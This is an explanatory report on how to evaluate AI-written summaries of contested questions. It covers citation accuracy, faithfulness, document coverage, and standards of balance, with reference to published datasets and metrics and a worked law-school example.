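# Measuring whether AI summaries of contested questions are balanced, fair and faithfully cited

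## What a summary of a contested question has to get right

Large language models can read a collection of documents and write a short summary with a citation after each sentence. People also ask for summaries of contested questions, such as "Is law school worth it?", on which informed people give opposing answers, each with real support. Because these questions have no agreed answer, an evaluator has to judge a summary by how it treats its sources rather than by whether its conclusion is right. This means checking whether the citations support the sentences, whether each view appears as its holders put it, how much of the material the summary uses, and whether it favours a side.

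Most evaluation research has not dealt with contested questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) surveys 36 benchmarks (standard test sets) for systems that look up sources before they write. One benchmark tests how a system combines differing opinions, and two test whether it finds differing perspectives. The other 33 are designed as if every question had a definite answer and contradiction between sources were noise.

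### From documents to a cited summary

In the simpler arrangement, the user supplies the documents. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) gave models a set of documents, a yes/no question and a number of topics, and asked for one cited paragraph per topic. The obvious method is to put everything into a single prompt. When they did this with GPT-4 on the expansion of the European Union, it cited three of the six documents and wrote mainly about the case in favour. Other systems summarise each document separately and then have a model merge the results.

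In the other arrangement, the system finds its own sources, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. As *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a search engine returns pages that seem relevant, the system pastes the user's question and those pages into a prompt, and a language model writes an answer in which each citation links to a page. "Deep research" products search and reason in several steps and produce a long report.

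Searching adds a stage at which one side can drop out. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the more closely a model follows the pages it receives, the more likely its answer is to reflect their mix of opinions. Ten highly relevant pages may all argue the same way. Filters that remove near-duplicates from the search results do not solve this. Two articles with opposite conclusions about law school use much the same vocabulary, so a filter may discard one as a repeat. Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which search tools retrieved the full range of perspectives in only 40% of cases.

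Systems also differ in when they add citations. Some write them together with the answer, while others write the answer first and then look for a source to attach to each sentence. The two kinds of citation look the same on the screen, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that citations added afterwards cannot reflect how the model arrived at what it wrote.

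### Stance, entailment and automatic judges

Three concepts recur in nearly every measurement.

Stance is the side a document or statement takes on the question, which can be yes, no or neutral. Some evaluators, such as Balepur and colleagues, label whole documents, while others, such as Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, label each statement in the answer. The choice matters because an article that favours law school may still contain a paragraph on debt that a critic could quote.

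A text entails a statement if a reader of the text would accept that the statement follows from it. A page reporting that the median graduate of a school earns $90,000 entails "at least half of its graduates earn $90,000 or more". It does not entail "the school is worth its fees", though somebody might use the figure to argue for that. Researchers train classifiers to recognise entailment using pairs of texts labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, used one to estimate whether a summary sentence covers a given document. They split the document into 100-word chunks, had the classifier estimate the probability that each chunk entails the sentence, and kept the highest estimate.

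A document can share a sentence's stance without supporting the sentence at all. An essay urging people to become lawyers and the sentence "law graduates rarely default on their loans" both take the yes side on whether to become a lawyer, but the essay may never mention loans. Stance and entailment are easy to confuse, partly because some stance detectors are entailment classifiers that researchers have trained further on stance labels.

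An automatic judge is a model that scores or labels another model's text in place of a human rater. Typically, the prompt contains a source and a sentence and asks whether the first supports the second. Researchers use judges because human raters cost more, which matters in a study like that of Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who needed about 80,000 such checks. People also carried out 100 of those checks, and the judge's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the judge is usable but has a good deal of error. Some of the error is systematic. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, warn that judges can favour a text because of its position in the prompt, or because it came from the same model as the judge. They therefore discarded every model's verdict on its own summaries.

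### Four properties that can fail separately

Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence that cites it. Faithfulness means the summary says only what its sources say and attributes each view to those who hold it. Document coverage is the share of the supplied documents that the summary cites. Balance is about how the summary divides its space between the sides.

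A summary can do well on any three of these and badly on the fourth, or the reverse. For example, a summary might cover ten documents on law school, some for and some against.

A summary can cite every source correctly and still leave out one side, for example by reporting six favourable articles and no critic. Yang and colleagues observe that such an answer can still do well on RAGAS, a set of metrics for retrieval systems. RAGAS checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved text, whether it addresses the question and how good the retrieval was, but none of its metrics directly measures a lean towards one side. Accurate citation does not guarantee balance in real products either. In the *DeepTRACE* audit of August 2025, 79.1% of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate, but 54.7% of its answers to debate questions did not include statements from both sides.

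A summary can include both sides and still misrepresent one of them. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) deliberately created summaries with this fault to see which metrics would catch it. One set of sources included the argument that a proposal by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, for an election police force threatens democracy. The altered summary said that the same source praised the proposal for strengthening democracy. Subtler errors are probably harder to spot. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a catalogue of errors in summaries of conversations, lists "speaker misattribution", where the summary mixes up who said what, and "viewpoint distortion", where it presents a speaker's claim as fact. Viewpoint distortion is serious when the question is contested, because readers get one side's argument as the summary's own account.

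A summary may cite all ten documents but cite them incorrectly. Wallat and colleagues give the example of the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" citing a page about Berlin's night-life. A system that cited every document this way would get full marks for document coverage, which is why Balepur and colleagues also checked citation accuracy.

A summary can also be accurate and balanced but fail on coverage. One accurate sentence for law school and one against, each drawn from a single document, would leave out eight of the ten documents and any arguments found only in them.

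People can find an answer slanted even when it was meant to be balanced. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large human evaluation of AI answers on political issues, recorded why participants disliked an answer. One-sided presentation was a reason for 49% of the disliked answers that models gave by default, and for 45% of the disliked answers that were meant to be balanced. Some participants objected instead to "both sides" framing where the evidence was lopsided. The standard for balance therefore has to be stated, because the same summary can meet one standard and fail another. Equal balance gives each side the same share of the summary. Proportional balance gives each side the share it has among the source documents, and evidence-weighted balance gives each side the share that the strength of its evidence warrants.

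### Why overlap with a reference summary cannot settle these matters

The traditional way to score a summary is to compare it with a reference, a human-written summary of the same material. ROUGE, the standard metric of this kind, measures the overlap in words and word sequences between the two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), evaluators can compute it as recall (how much of the reference appears in the summary), precision (how much of the summary appears in the reference) or a mix of the two. BLEU is a similar metric from machine translation.

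Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) gives the example of two sentences about writing a paper in Vancouver that contradict each other but differ only by the word "not". On a contested question, that word determines which side a sentence supports. Overlap metrics also penalize good paraphrases for using different words. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that two such metrics, ROUGE and BLEU, correlated weakly or negatively with human judgement on most of the datasets it tested. ROUGE did well on patents, where summaries need to keep the exact terminology.

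Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, provide the most telling comparison. They had models summarise what the American left and right say about an issue, and political science students rated how well each summary captured the view, including its stance and the reasoning behind it. The ratings separated the models clearly and ROUGE-1, the version that counts single words, barely did. (The ROUGE scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100 and give the left-perspective summaries first.)

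| Model | ROUGE-1, left / right | Human rating of stance | Human rating of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 25.7 / 25.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Mixtral | 25.6 / 25.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 / 26.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Two competent people summarising the same dispute will choose different points, so a score based on comparison with a reference summary depends on whose summary the evaluator uses. *Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task* (2022) scored the same machine summaries of differing news accounts against several references. The scores from one reference correlated with those from another at only 0.33 to 0.38 on average. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that human references, like the models' summaries, often underrepresent some groups' opinions. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found human references ahead of GPT-5.4,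 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on informativeness and faithfulness. But even a high-quality reference is only one of many acceptable summaries, and counting shared words is a crude way to compare two texts.

I would not call overlap useless, though.

Ri and colleagues tested ROUGE, which measures word overlap, on 370 summaries with known omissions and errors. Its recall form had a correlation of 0.47 with how many of a side's arguments a summary included, but close to zero with whether those arguments really belonged to that side. On the second task, the precision form had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.71 for an automatic judge. Overlap gives a rough idea of how much a summary contains, but it can't show whether a citation is right because the comparison never involves the cited document.

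### Fairness and faithfulness in the literature

Anyone comparing published scores has to check the definitions first, because "faithfulness" and "fairness", the two most common terms in the field, each have several meanings. In summarisation research, "unfaithful" usually describes content inconsistent with the source, as in *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020). In *MoDS*, "faithfulness" means that the yes/no split among the cited documents matches the split among all the documents supplied, so a summary could be perfectly faithful and still misquote every source. Zhang and colleagues call much the same idea "ratio fairness", while "fairness" in *MoDS* means an even split.

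| Word | Where | What it means there | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Balepur and colleagues | Cited documents split evenly between yes and no | Equal balance |
| Fairness | Zhang and colleagues | No group gets less than its share of the source text | Proportional balance |
| Fairness | Li and colleagues | Documents on each side are equally likely to be covered | Coverage, compared between the sides |
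| Faithfulness | Balepur and colleagues | Cited documents split as the supplied documents do | Proportional balance |
| Faithfulness | Durmus and colleagues | Content is consistent with the source | Faithfulness |
| Faithfulness | Ri and colleagues | Share of the included key points that belong to the intended side | Faithfulness, counted in key points |
| Faithfulness | Wallat and colleagues | The cited document supports the statement and the model really drew on it | Reliance on the source |

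A key point is one distinct argument in a source. The four properties don't include whether the model relied on the source, because readers can't tell that from the finished summary. A model may generate an answer from its training data and then find a page that supports it. Wallat and colleagues found this pattern in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. Other papers use different labels. *Super Research* (2026), for instance, has an "objectivity score" for how well a report balances competing arguments and conveys how unsettled the question is.

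### The worked example

All the calculations use one small invented example, in which ten documents address the question "Is law school worth it?" The answer is yes in documents 1 to 6 and no in documents 7 to 10. The summary has two topic paragraphs, A on careers and B on cost.

| Sentence | Text | Cites | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lawyers earn more over a career than most other graduates. | Document 1 | Yes |
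| A2 | A law degree opens jobs in business and government. | Document 2 | Yes |
| A3 | Demand for lawyers holds up in recessions. | Documents 1 and 3 | Yes |
| B1 | Scholarships lower the price for many students. | Document 2 | Yes |
| B2 | Most graduates pay off their loans within ten years. | Document 4 | Yes |
| B3 | Critics answer that law school is a bad investment for everyone. | Document 7 | No |

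All but two of the citations are sound. Sentence A3 cites document 3, which is about the intellectual training that law school provides and contains nothing on recessions. Document 1 does support the sentence. Document 7 argues that law school is a bad investment for students who borrow the full price to attend a low-ranked school, but sentence B3 omits that condition and so attributes a much broader claim to the critics than they made.

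## Choosing the questions, the documents and the standard of balance

Five of the six sentences in the law school summary support the yes side. Before calling that a fault, an evaluator has to decide whether the question deserves a balanced answer, how much of the summary each side should get, and which documents and stance labels to use in measuring balance.

### Which questions deserve balance

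Balepur and colleagues limit their task to yes/no questions on which the documents hold "equally-valid" opposing views. They exclude questions such as "Is the earth flat?" because a balanced summary could spread misinformation. A summary with three sentences for a flat earth and three against would get full marks for equal balance, so researchers have to exclude such questions before scoring.

False balance is journalists' term for presenting an issue as more evenly divided than the evidence supports. *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* warns that equal coverage for contrarians misleads the public when scientists have reached a consensus. Models don't always make this mistake. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three open models respond to users who doubt the science on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found no shift towards false balance. But a developer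 who tunes a system to score well on equal coverage could train the mistake into it.

The standard "equally valid" is hard to apply. Balepur and colleagues can check whether both answers are common among the documents, but this is little evidence of either answer's merits. They depend on whoever wrote the questions to judge those. Debate enthusiasts chose the topics in one of their two datasets. The other, ConflictingQA, comes from *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), for which GPT-4 wrote controversial questions in 191 categories. These include creationism, telepathy and ufology as well as pharmacology and constitutional law.

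Nor does disagreement among web pages show that a question is contested. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that Google searches on as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can return pages that conflict. Wan and colleagues give examples of conflicts that disappear on a closer look:

- Pages disagree on whether coral snakes live in Africa because some mean Old World species and others mean American ones.
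- Pages disagree on whether Florida panthers are close to extinction because some describe the population's decline and others its later recovery.
- Pages disagree on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics because one is about erythritol and another is about xylitol.

A good summary would explain the misunderstanding in each case. Giving each side half the space would preserve it.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires an article to represent every significant view that reliable sources have published. Its "due weight" rule gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in those sources, regardless of its popularity with the public or with editors. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a rough test. A majority view should be easy to support from standard reference works, and a significant minority view should have prominent adherents whom an editor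 can name. The view of a tiny minority stays out even if it is true. When reputable sources contradict each other and are about equally prominent, editors describe both positions and work for balance.

An evaluator can use this test without deciding who is right, but people will then argue about which sources are reliable. That argument is manageable for questions about vaccines, where medical bodies publish their positions. It is harder for questions about law school, where the useful sources range from earnings statistics to the regrets of former students.

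Some questions need an answer with qualifications rather than an even split between views. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, "Should we all get vaccinated?" in September 2025. It retrieved reliable pages with differing views but replied that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone, without mentioning exceptions such as people with allergies. Giving half the summary to arguments against vaccination would misrepresent medical opinion, but the reply should have included the exceptions. It helps to separate the parts of such a question that are matters of evidence, such as whether a vaccine is safe for most people, from those that are partly matters of values, such as whether the state should require it.

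### Who should decide

The people who build the dataset usually decide what counts as balanced. They can apply one rule to every question, which keeps the results comparable, but no research team has expertise in 191 subjects. Subject experts are better placed to say whether the evidence has settled an empirical question, as an economist would be on the financial return on a law degree. But experts cost more, and their expertise gives them no special authority on values, such as how much a student should mind being in debt.

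Another option is to rely on a community such as Wikipedia's editors or the users of a debate site. Outsiders can see and challenge its decisions, but volunteers work on what interests them and may share a background.

Developers also set rules for their own models. Anthropic wants its model Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and to be accurate on every topic. Publishing such a rule lets outsiders test the model against it. But someone still has to decide which questions are political, and a company that decides this for its own evaluation is helping to set the standard its model must meet. Balepur and colleagues raise the possibility of letting users choose between a balanced summary and one that concentrates on a single side. This respects what the user wants to know, but two systems that follow different users' wishes are no longer doing the same task.

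People who know the subject and did not build the system under test should classify every evaluation question before they see any summaries, and publish their reasons. If they can't agree on how to classify a question, it is better to report its scores separately than to drop it, because users will ask such questions.

### Equal, proportional and evidence-weighted balance

Suppose the law school question passes, and six of the ten documents answer yes while four answer no. Suppose also that a reviewer finds data in all four critical documents but in only two of the six favourable ones, and that the other four are opinion pieces. If the reviewer gives weight only to documents with data, two answer yes and four answer no. The best six-sentence summary is then different under each of the three standards.

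| Yes / no sentences | Equal balance (target 50% yes) | Proportional balance (target 60% yes) | Evidence-weighted balance (target 33% yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | Meets it | Slightly too critical | Too favourable |
| 4 / 2 | Too favourable | Closest possible | Too favourable |
| 2 / 4 | Too critical | Too critical | Meets it |
| 5 / 1 (the summary in the example) | Too favourable | Too favourable | Too favourable |

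The example summary fails on every standard, so the choice of standard affects only how badly it fails. But if a summary had three sentences on each side, an evaluator could praise it or mark it down for favouring law school, depending on the standard.

The best argument for equal balance is that readers making a decision need to see the strongest case for each side. The number of documents on each side may reflect only who had a reason to publish. For example, law schools have admissions offices that write web pages, so pages promoting law school may outnumber those by disappointed graduates. Balepur and colleagues consider equal balance more important than proportional balance for their task, although they report both. The obvious objection to equal balance is that it can create false balance. A practical objection is that a side with only one good argument can fill half a summary only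 by repeating it or adding weak ones.

Agrawal and colleagues argue for proportional balance by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Let θ be the state of affairs that a question is about, and D the documents. On a factual question, the probability distribution P(θ | D) narrows to the one true value, θ*, as documents accumulate. When the question is what people think, P(θ | D) instead approaches P_pop(θ), the spread of opinion in the population. Reading more documents gives a better picture of the disagreement but does not remove it. If 80% of a hotel's guests liked it, a summary that gives complaints half the space misrepresents their opinions.

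This argument assumes that the documents are a fair sample of the population, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. Web searches don't provide one. Agrawal and colleagues cite a benchmark in which search tools leaned towards pages on the supporting side, at about 58.5%, and a summary in proportion to those pages would lean the same way. The evaluator also has to decide which proportions matter, because search results can become more representative in sentiment but less representative of the people speaking. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues had a model add opinion labels to posts from a forum for online sellers before indexing them. The posts that a search returned then came closer to the forum's overall mix of positive and negative sentiment. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to match another, fell from 8.87 to 7.24. But the share of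 business-size groups with at least one post among the results also fell, from 78.3% to 68.1%.

Evidence-weighted balance is the only one of the three standards that takes account of whether a side is right. *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates* cites research in which readers formed more accurate beliefs when coverage acknowledged both sides and explained where the weight of evidence or expert opinion lay. But the result depends on the judgement of whoever weighs the evidence. In the law school example, a reviewer who gave some credit to a well-argued opinion piece would have set a different target.

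Wan and colleagues found a reason for caution about using a model to weigh evidence. They showed models pairs of paragraphs with opposite answers, asked for a yes or no, and counted how often each paragraph's answer won. Editing a paragraph to add scientific references or make its tone more objective either left its win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question raised it. The models tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, date from 2023, and current ones may well do better. Anyone who wants a model to weigh evidence should repeat this test on it first.

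No standard suits every question. Equal balance is a sensible default for a personal decision, such as whether to attend law school, because the answer depends on the reader's circumstances and which documents were collected is partly a matter of chance. Proportional balance fits questions about what a group thinks, if the documents are a fair sample of the group. If researchers have largely settled an empirical question, only evidence-weighted balance avoids misleading the reader. Evaluators should name the standard they chose next to the score, because the formulas for equal and proportional balance differ only in the target split.

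### Where the documents come from

Wan and colleagues built ConflictingQA by searching for each side of a question separately. They used a model to rewrite every question as an affirmative and a negative statement, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and took the top 20 Google results for each. GPT-4 and Claude Instant then each judged the stance of every page, because a search for "aspartame is safe" also returns pages that argue the opposite. Wan and colleagues kept a page only if the two models agreed.

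Searching this way makes it likely that both sides appear, whatever their real strength. But Liu, Halfaker and colleagues still count 79 of the full set of 434 questions as having no conflict among their documents.

Balepur and colleagues filtered this material further, dropping questions with fewer than five sources and those where the smaller side had less than a quarter of the documents. They also removed pages that contained none of the question's content words. This left 290 questions with an average of 10.5 documents each, of which 65% were on the larger side and 35% on the smaller.

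They also built a dataset of their own, DebateQFS, from Debatepedia, a site where users collected sources for and against a proposal. The site is no longer online, so they worked from archived copies. They turned each topic, such as a carbon tax, into a yes/no question and downloaded the pages that users had listed as supporting or refuting it. The same filters left 183 questions, with 9.9 documents each and an average split of 62% to 38%. Here the labels come from people, but they record how a debater used a page, which may differ from what the page argues as a whole. (ProCon, another debate site, supplied the debate questions for the *DeepTRACE* audit.)

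Because the filter on the smaller side keeps the splits close to even, a system can do well on equal and proportional balance together, as Balepur and colleagues point out. Neither dataset therefore tests what a system does when nine documents out of ten agree, which is where the two standards conflict most and false balance is most likely.

In *DebateQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) drop the yes/no format. They gathered questions from ConflictingQA, from an earlier collection of controversial questions and from the web. For each question, they found three to five documents on domains they trusted, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the distinct points of view and expanded each into a long, self-contained answer. Three annotators then checked whether the documents supported these answers and whether each answer addressed the question from a particular perspective. Their agreement (Fleiss'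 kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.66 on the first check and 0.60 on the second. Xu and colleagues removed 767 answers that at least two annotators had rejected.

PoliSum, the dataset Deas and McKeown used to compare left and right summaries, comes from The Flip Side, a newsletter that publishes commentary from both sides of American politics. For each side of a topic, it has about five passages and a one-sentence reference summary. The even split is an editorial choice, so the dataset can't be used to measure how common each view is. It also leaves out topics on which the two parties largely agree.

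| Dataset | Questions or topics | Documents for each | Sides | Who assigned the sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA, after filtering | 290 | 10.5 web pages | Yes/no, split 65/35 | Two models that had to agree |
| DebateQFS | 183 | 9.9 web pages | Yes/no, split 62/38 | Debatepedia's users |
| DebateQA | 2,941 | 3 to 5 web pages | Several points of view | GPT-4, with three annotators checking |
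| PoliSum | 907 | 9.6 passages | Left/right, split evenly | The Flip Side's editors |

Anyone using these datasets still needs to look at the documents. Balepur and colleagues assume that theirs are factual and written in good faith, and they suggest adding a fact-checking step where that is doubtful. Documents can also be outdated. One outline in their paper, on the benefits of electric cars, relies on pages about General Motors' lead-acid EV1 and the Bush administration's opposition to quotas, so even a balanced summary of those pages could be decades out of date.

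### What a single yes/no label leaves out

Documents average 58 paragraphs in the filtered ConflictingQA and 26 in DebateQFS. Each document has a single label covering all its paragraphs, so when a summary cites a favourable article for its one critical paragraph, the citation still counts towards the yes side.

Labels also omit the conditions on an author's answer. Document 7 in the law school example argues against borrowing the full price to attend a low-ranked school. It is labeled no, just as a document opposing law school for everyone would be, though its author might well answer yes for a student with a scholarship.

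Keeping only the pages on which two models agree probably makes this worse. The models are most likely to disagree about pages that argue both sides, so the filter tends to remove those pages and leave a collection more polarised than the web it came from.

Many questions have more than two sides. For "Does birth order influence personality traits?", DebateQA lists three views: that birth order has no meaningful effect on broad personality traits, that firstborns score higher on intelligence, and that birth order has no effect on four named traits. A yes/no scheme would count one "yes" and two "no"s, yet all three views could be true. PoliSum's two sides are political camps, which may not be answering the same question. On the Hollywood strike, the left's summary backs the strikers, arguing that AI threatens workers, while the right's blames Hollywood's troubles on its embrace of leftist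 politics and takes no position on AI.

A longer list of views does not protect against false balance either. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of how crop circles form, and one of the views they list is that extraterrestrials make them. Their diversity score is higher when an answer contains more of the listed views, so an answer would score lower for omitting the extraterrestrial explanation.

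The wording of a question can favour one answer. ConflictingQA includes "Can nuclear power solve climate change?" Someone who wants many more reactors but doubts that they would be enough has to answer no, just like someone who wants none. "Are electric cars really green?" invites a sceptical reply. Xu and colleagues give "Does Donald Trump have a terrible character?" as an example of a question people ask chatbots. An evaluator can test for this by asking a supporter and an opponent whether they accept the wording, or by comparing the summaries produced for opposite versions of the question ("Is law school worth it?" and "Is law school a waste of money?").

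### How often the labels are wrong

Balepur and colleagues compared some of their system's stance labels with human ratings. Their system writes an outline in which GPT-4 marks each fact as support for yes or for no. For ten document collections, annotators rated every paragraph on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, giving 7,592 annotations. The researchers added up each paragraph's ratings to get a human label, used a search tool to find the paragraph each fact had probably come from, and compared the two labels. The labels matched in 78% to 81% of cases, depending on the number of topics in the outline. Some mismatches may have occurred because the search tool picked the wrong paragraph. The check covers only the labels in the outline, not the whole-document labels used for the balance scores.

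An error rate of 20% does more than add noise. Suppose that a labeller is right 80% of the time on both sides and that the true share of yes sentences is p. The expected measured share is then

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

In the law school summary p is 5/6, or 83%, and the formula gives 70%. It gives 80% for a summary with only yes sentences and 50% for an evenly split one. Labelling errors of this kind therefore make one-sided summaries look more balanced than they are. An evaluator who knows the error rate can reverse the formula to correct for this, but only for an average over many summaries. In a single summary of six sentences, the chance that every label is right is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the labeller makes more mistakes on one side than on the other, even a balanced summary will appear to lean.

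Newer models seem to do better, although the tests are not directly comparable. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, then used the labels to determine whether the documents conflicted. On ConflictingQA, this gave the right answer for 93.5% of items with a conflict and 83.5% of items without one. The second figure was the lowest for conflict-free items on any of their datasets. One mislabelled document is enough to create a false conflict, and opinion pages offer many chances to mislabel.

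They also examined 50 of the mistakes from all their datasets by hand. In 28 cases, the reference label was outdated or wrong. In another 11, the document contained statements on both sides. For example, one page said that some experts think cats can read human emotions, but concluded that there was no scientific evidence for it. The reference label was "support" and the model's was "contradict", but a careful person could defend either.

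Smaller specialised classifiers can be much worse. Deas and McKeown used one to score how well summaries captured each side's stance, then compared its scores with political science students' ratings. The correlation was 0.05 for the left and −0.10 for the right, no better than chance.

Anyone who relies on automatic stance labels should have two people label a sample by hand, with "mixed" and "neutral" among the options, and report the automatic labels' error rate separately for each side. The sample should use the same unit as the balance score. If the score counts sentences, checking labels on whole documents is a poor test of its accuracy.

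## Checking whether each citation supports its sentence

Citations need checking first because evaluators often calculate the other scores from them. Balepur and colleagues, for example, calculate both coverage and balance from the list of cited documents, without checking what the sentences say. The law school summary cites five of its ten documents, four favourable and one critical. Two of these citations are bad, including the one to the critical document, document 7, which the summary misreports. Removing them leaves three cited documents, all favourable.

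Balepur and colleagues had a model check the citations of all ten systems they compared, and found between 93% and almost 100% of them accurate. Bad citations are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences they report in coverage and balance. (For five-topic summaries, the accuracy figures on their two datasets are identical to three decimals for every system, which looks like a copying error. The three-topic figures differ and are just as high.)

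### Building the two tables

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues automate the whole check in DeepTRACE. A model splits the answer into sentences and marks filler such as "That's a great question!", so that they can exclude it when counting unsupported statements. They then record which sources each sentence cites and download the text of every source. Finally, a judge model compares every sentence with every source to decide whether the source supports it.

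Splitting the text into claims is hard. "Lawyers earn more than most graduates and rarely regret their choice" makes two claims, and a source may support only the first. Other sentences mean little on their own, so before testing one such as "It also lowers the price", an evaluator has to identify what "it" refers to. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer in which a model attached citations to the single word "novel", leaving it unclear what the sources were supposed to support.

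With six sentences and ten documents, the law school summary needs 60 tests. The first table shows which documents each sentence cites. Blank cells count as 0.

| Cites | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (earnings) | 1 | | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| A2 (other jobs) | | 1 | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| A3 (recessions) | 1 | | 1 | | | | | | | | 2 |
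| B1 (scholarships) | | 1 | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| B2 (loans) | | | | 1 | | | | | | | 1 |
| B3 (critics) | | | | | | | 1 | | | | 1 |

The second table shows which documents support each sentence, whether or not the summary cites them.

| Supports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (earnings) | 1 | | | 1 | 1 | | | | 1 | | 4 |
| A2 (other jobs) | | 1 | | | | 1 | | | | | 2 |
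| A3 (recessions) | 1 | | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| B1 (scholarships) | | 1 | | | 1 | | | 1 | | | 3 |
| B2 (loans) | | | | 1 | | 1 | | | | | 2 |
| B3 (critics) | | | | | | | | | | | 0 |

Documents 8 and 9 answer no to the main question, but document 8 states that scholarships lower the price and document 9 states that lawyers earn more. No document supports sentence B3.

### Accuracy, thoroughness and unsupported statements

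Let C(i, j) be 1 if sentence i cites document j, and S(i, j) be 1 if document j supports sentence i. Multiplying the two tables cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is correct, which happens five times here. DeepTRACE then defines:

citation accuracy = Σ C(i, j) × S(i, j) / Σ C(i, j) = 5/7, or 71%

citation thoroughness = Σ C(i, j) × S(i, j) / Σ S(i, j) = 5/12, or 42%

unsupported statements = relevant sentences with no 1 in the support table / all relevant sentences = 1/6, or 17%

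Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also set thresholds, drawing on an earlier study of users. They call accuracy acceptable at 90% or above and problematic below 50%. For thoroughness, the limits are 50% and 20%. For unsupported statements, where lower is better, they are 10% and 25%. The law school summary is borderline on all three measures.

Accuracy is easy to inflate. If the summary kept only the citation in sentence A1, its accuracy would be 100%. Adding a sentence such as "Law school is a form of professional training", with four citations that all support it, would raise accuracy to 9/11, or 82%. In an example of such padding from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long the character Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. It cited three documents for the title, which was already in the question, and none for the answer, "three months".

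Low thoroughness is often harmless. Four documents support sentence A1, and citing them all would mostly add clutter. But on a contested question, which of the four the summary cites can matter. A sceptical reader would probably find the claim about earnings more convincing if the summary cited document 9, whose author opposes law school.

The measure of unsupported statements counts a sentence as supported if any listed source supports it, even one the sentence doesn't cite. If sentence A3 cited only document 3, it would still count as supported because document 1 contains the same claim, but a reader who followed the citation would find nothing about recessions. DeepTRACE's illustration includes a statement like this, which cites the fourth of five sources when only a different one supports it. To catch such cases, an evaluator needs to score each sentence against only the documents it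 cites.

### Recall and precision in ALCE

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced scores of this kind with ALCE, a benchmark of factual questions that many later papers use. They divided the sources into 100-word passages, which are easier to check than whole web pages, and used an entailment classifier as the judge. Write φ(text, sentence) = 1 if the text entails the sentence, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence s that cites a set of passages C:

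citation recall of s = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A summary's recall is the average of its sentences' scores. Sentence A3 gets 1, because the joined text still includes document 1. Sentence B3 gets 0, so the summary has a recall of 5/6, or 83%. A sentence without citations also gets 0, so leaving citations out can't raise a summary's recall.

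Precision applies to individual citations. A citation c gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not "irrelevant". It is irrelevant if both of these hold:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C joined together, s) = 1

The citation of document 3 in sentence A3 gets 0 because the document doesn't support the sentence on its own, and the sentence is supported without it. The citation of document 7 also gets 0, because sentence B3 has a recall of 0. Precision is therefore 5/7, the same as DeepTRACE's citation accuracy.

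The two measures differ when sources support a sentence only in combination. Suppose a summary states that lawyers' pay has risen more slowly than tuition, citing one document on pay and another on tuition. DeepTRACE tests each document separately and would count both citations as wrong. ALCE joins the documents, finds that together they entail the sentence, and counts both citations as correct. I think ALCE is right, since a good summary of a dispute should combine sources in this way.

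A summary can score high on both citation recall and precision and still be poor. Gao and colleagues copied out the top search result and cited it as its own source. This scored 99.4% on recall and precision, compared with a recall of 73.6% for ChatGPT's normal answers. Copying only the first two sentences scored 98.7%. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness to catch such copying. A contested question has no correct answer to compare with, so the evaluator has to check coverage and balance to catch a summary that copies one side's article.

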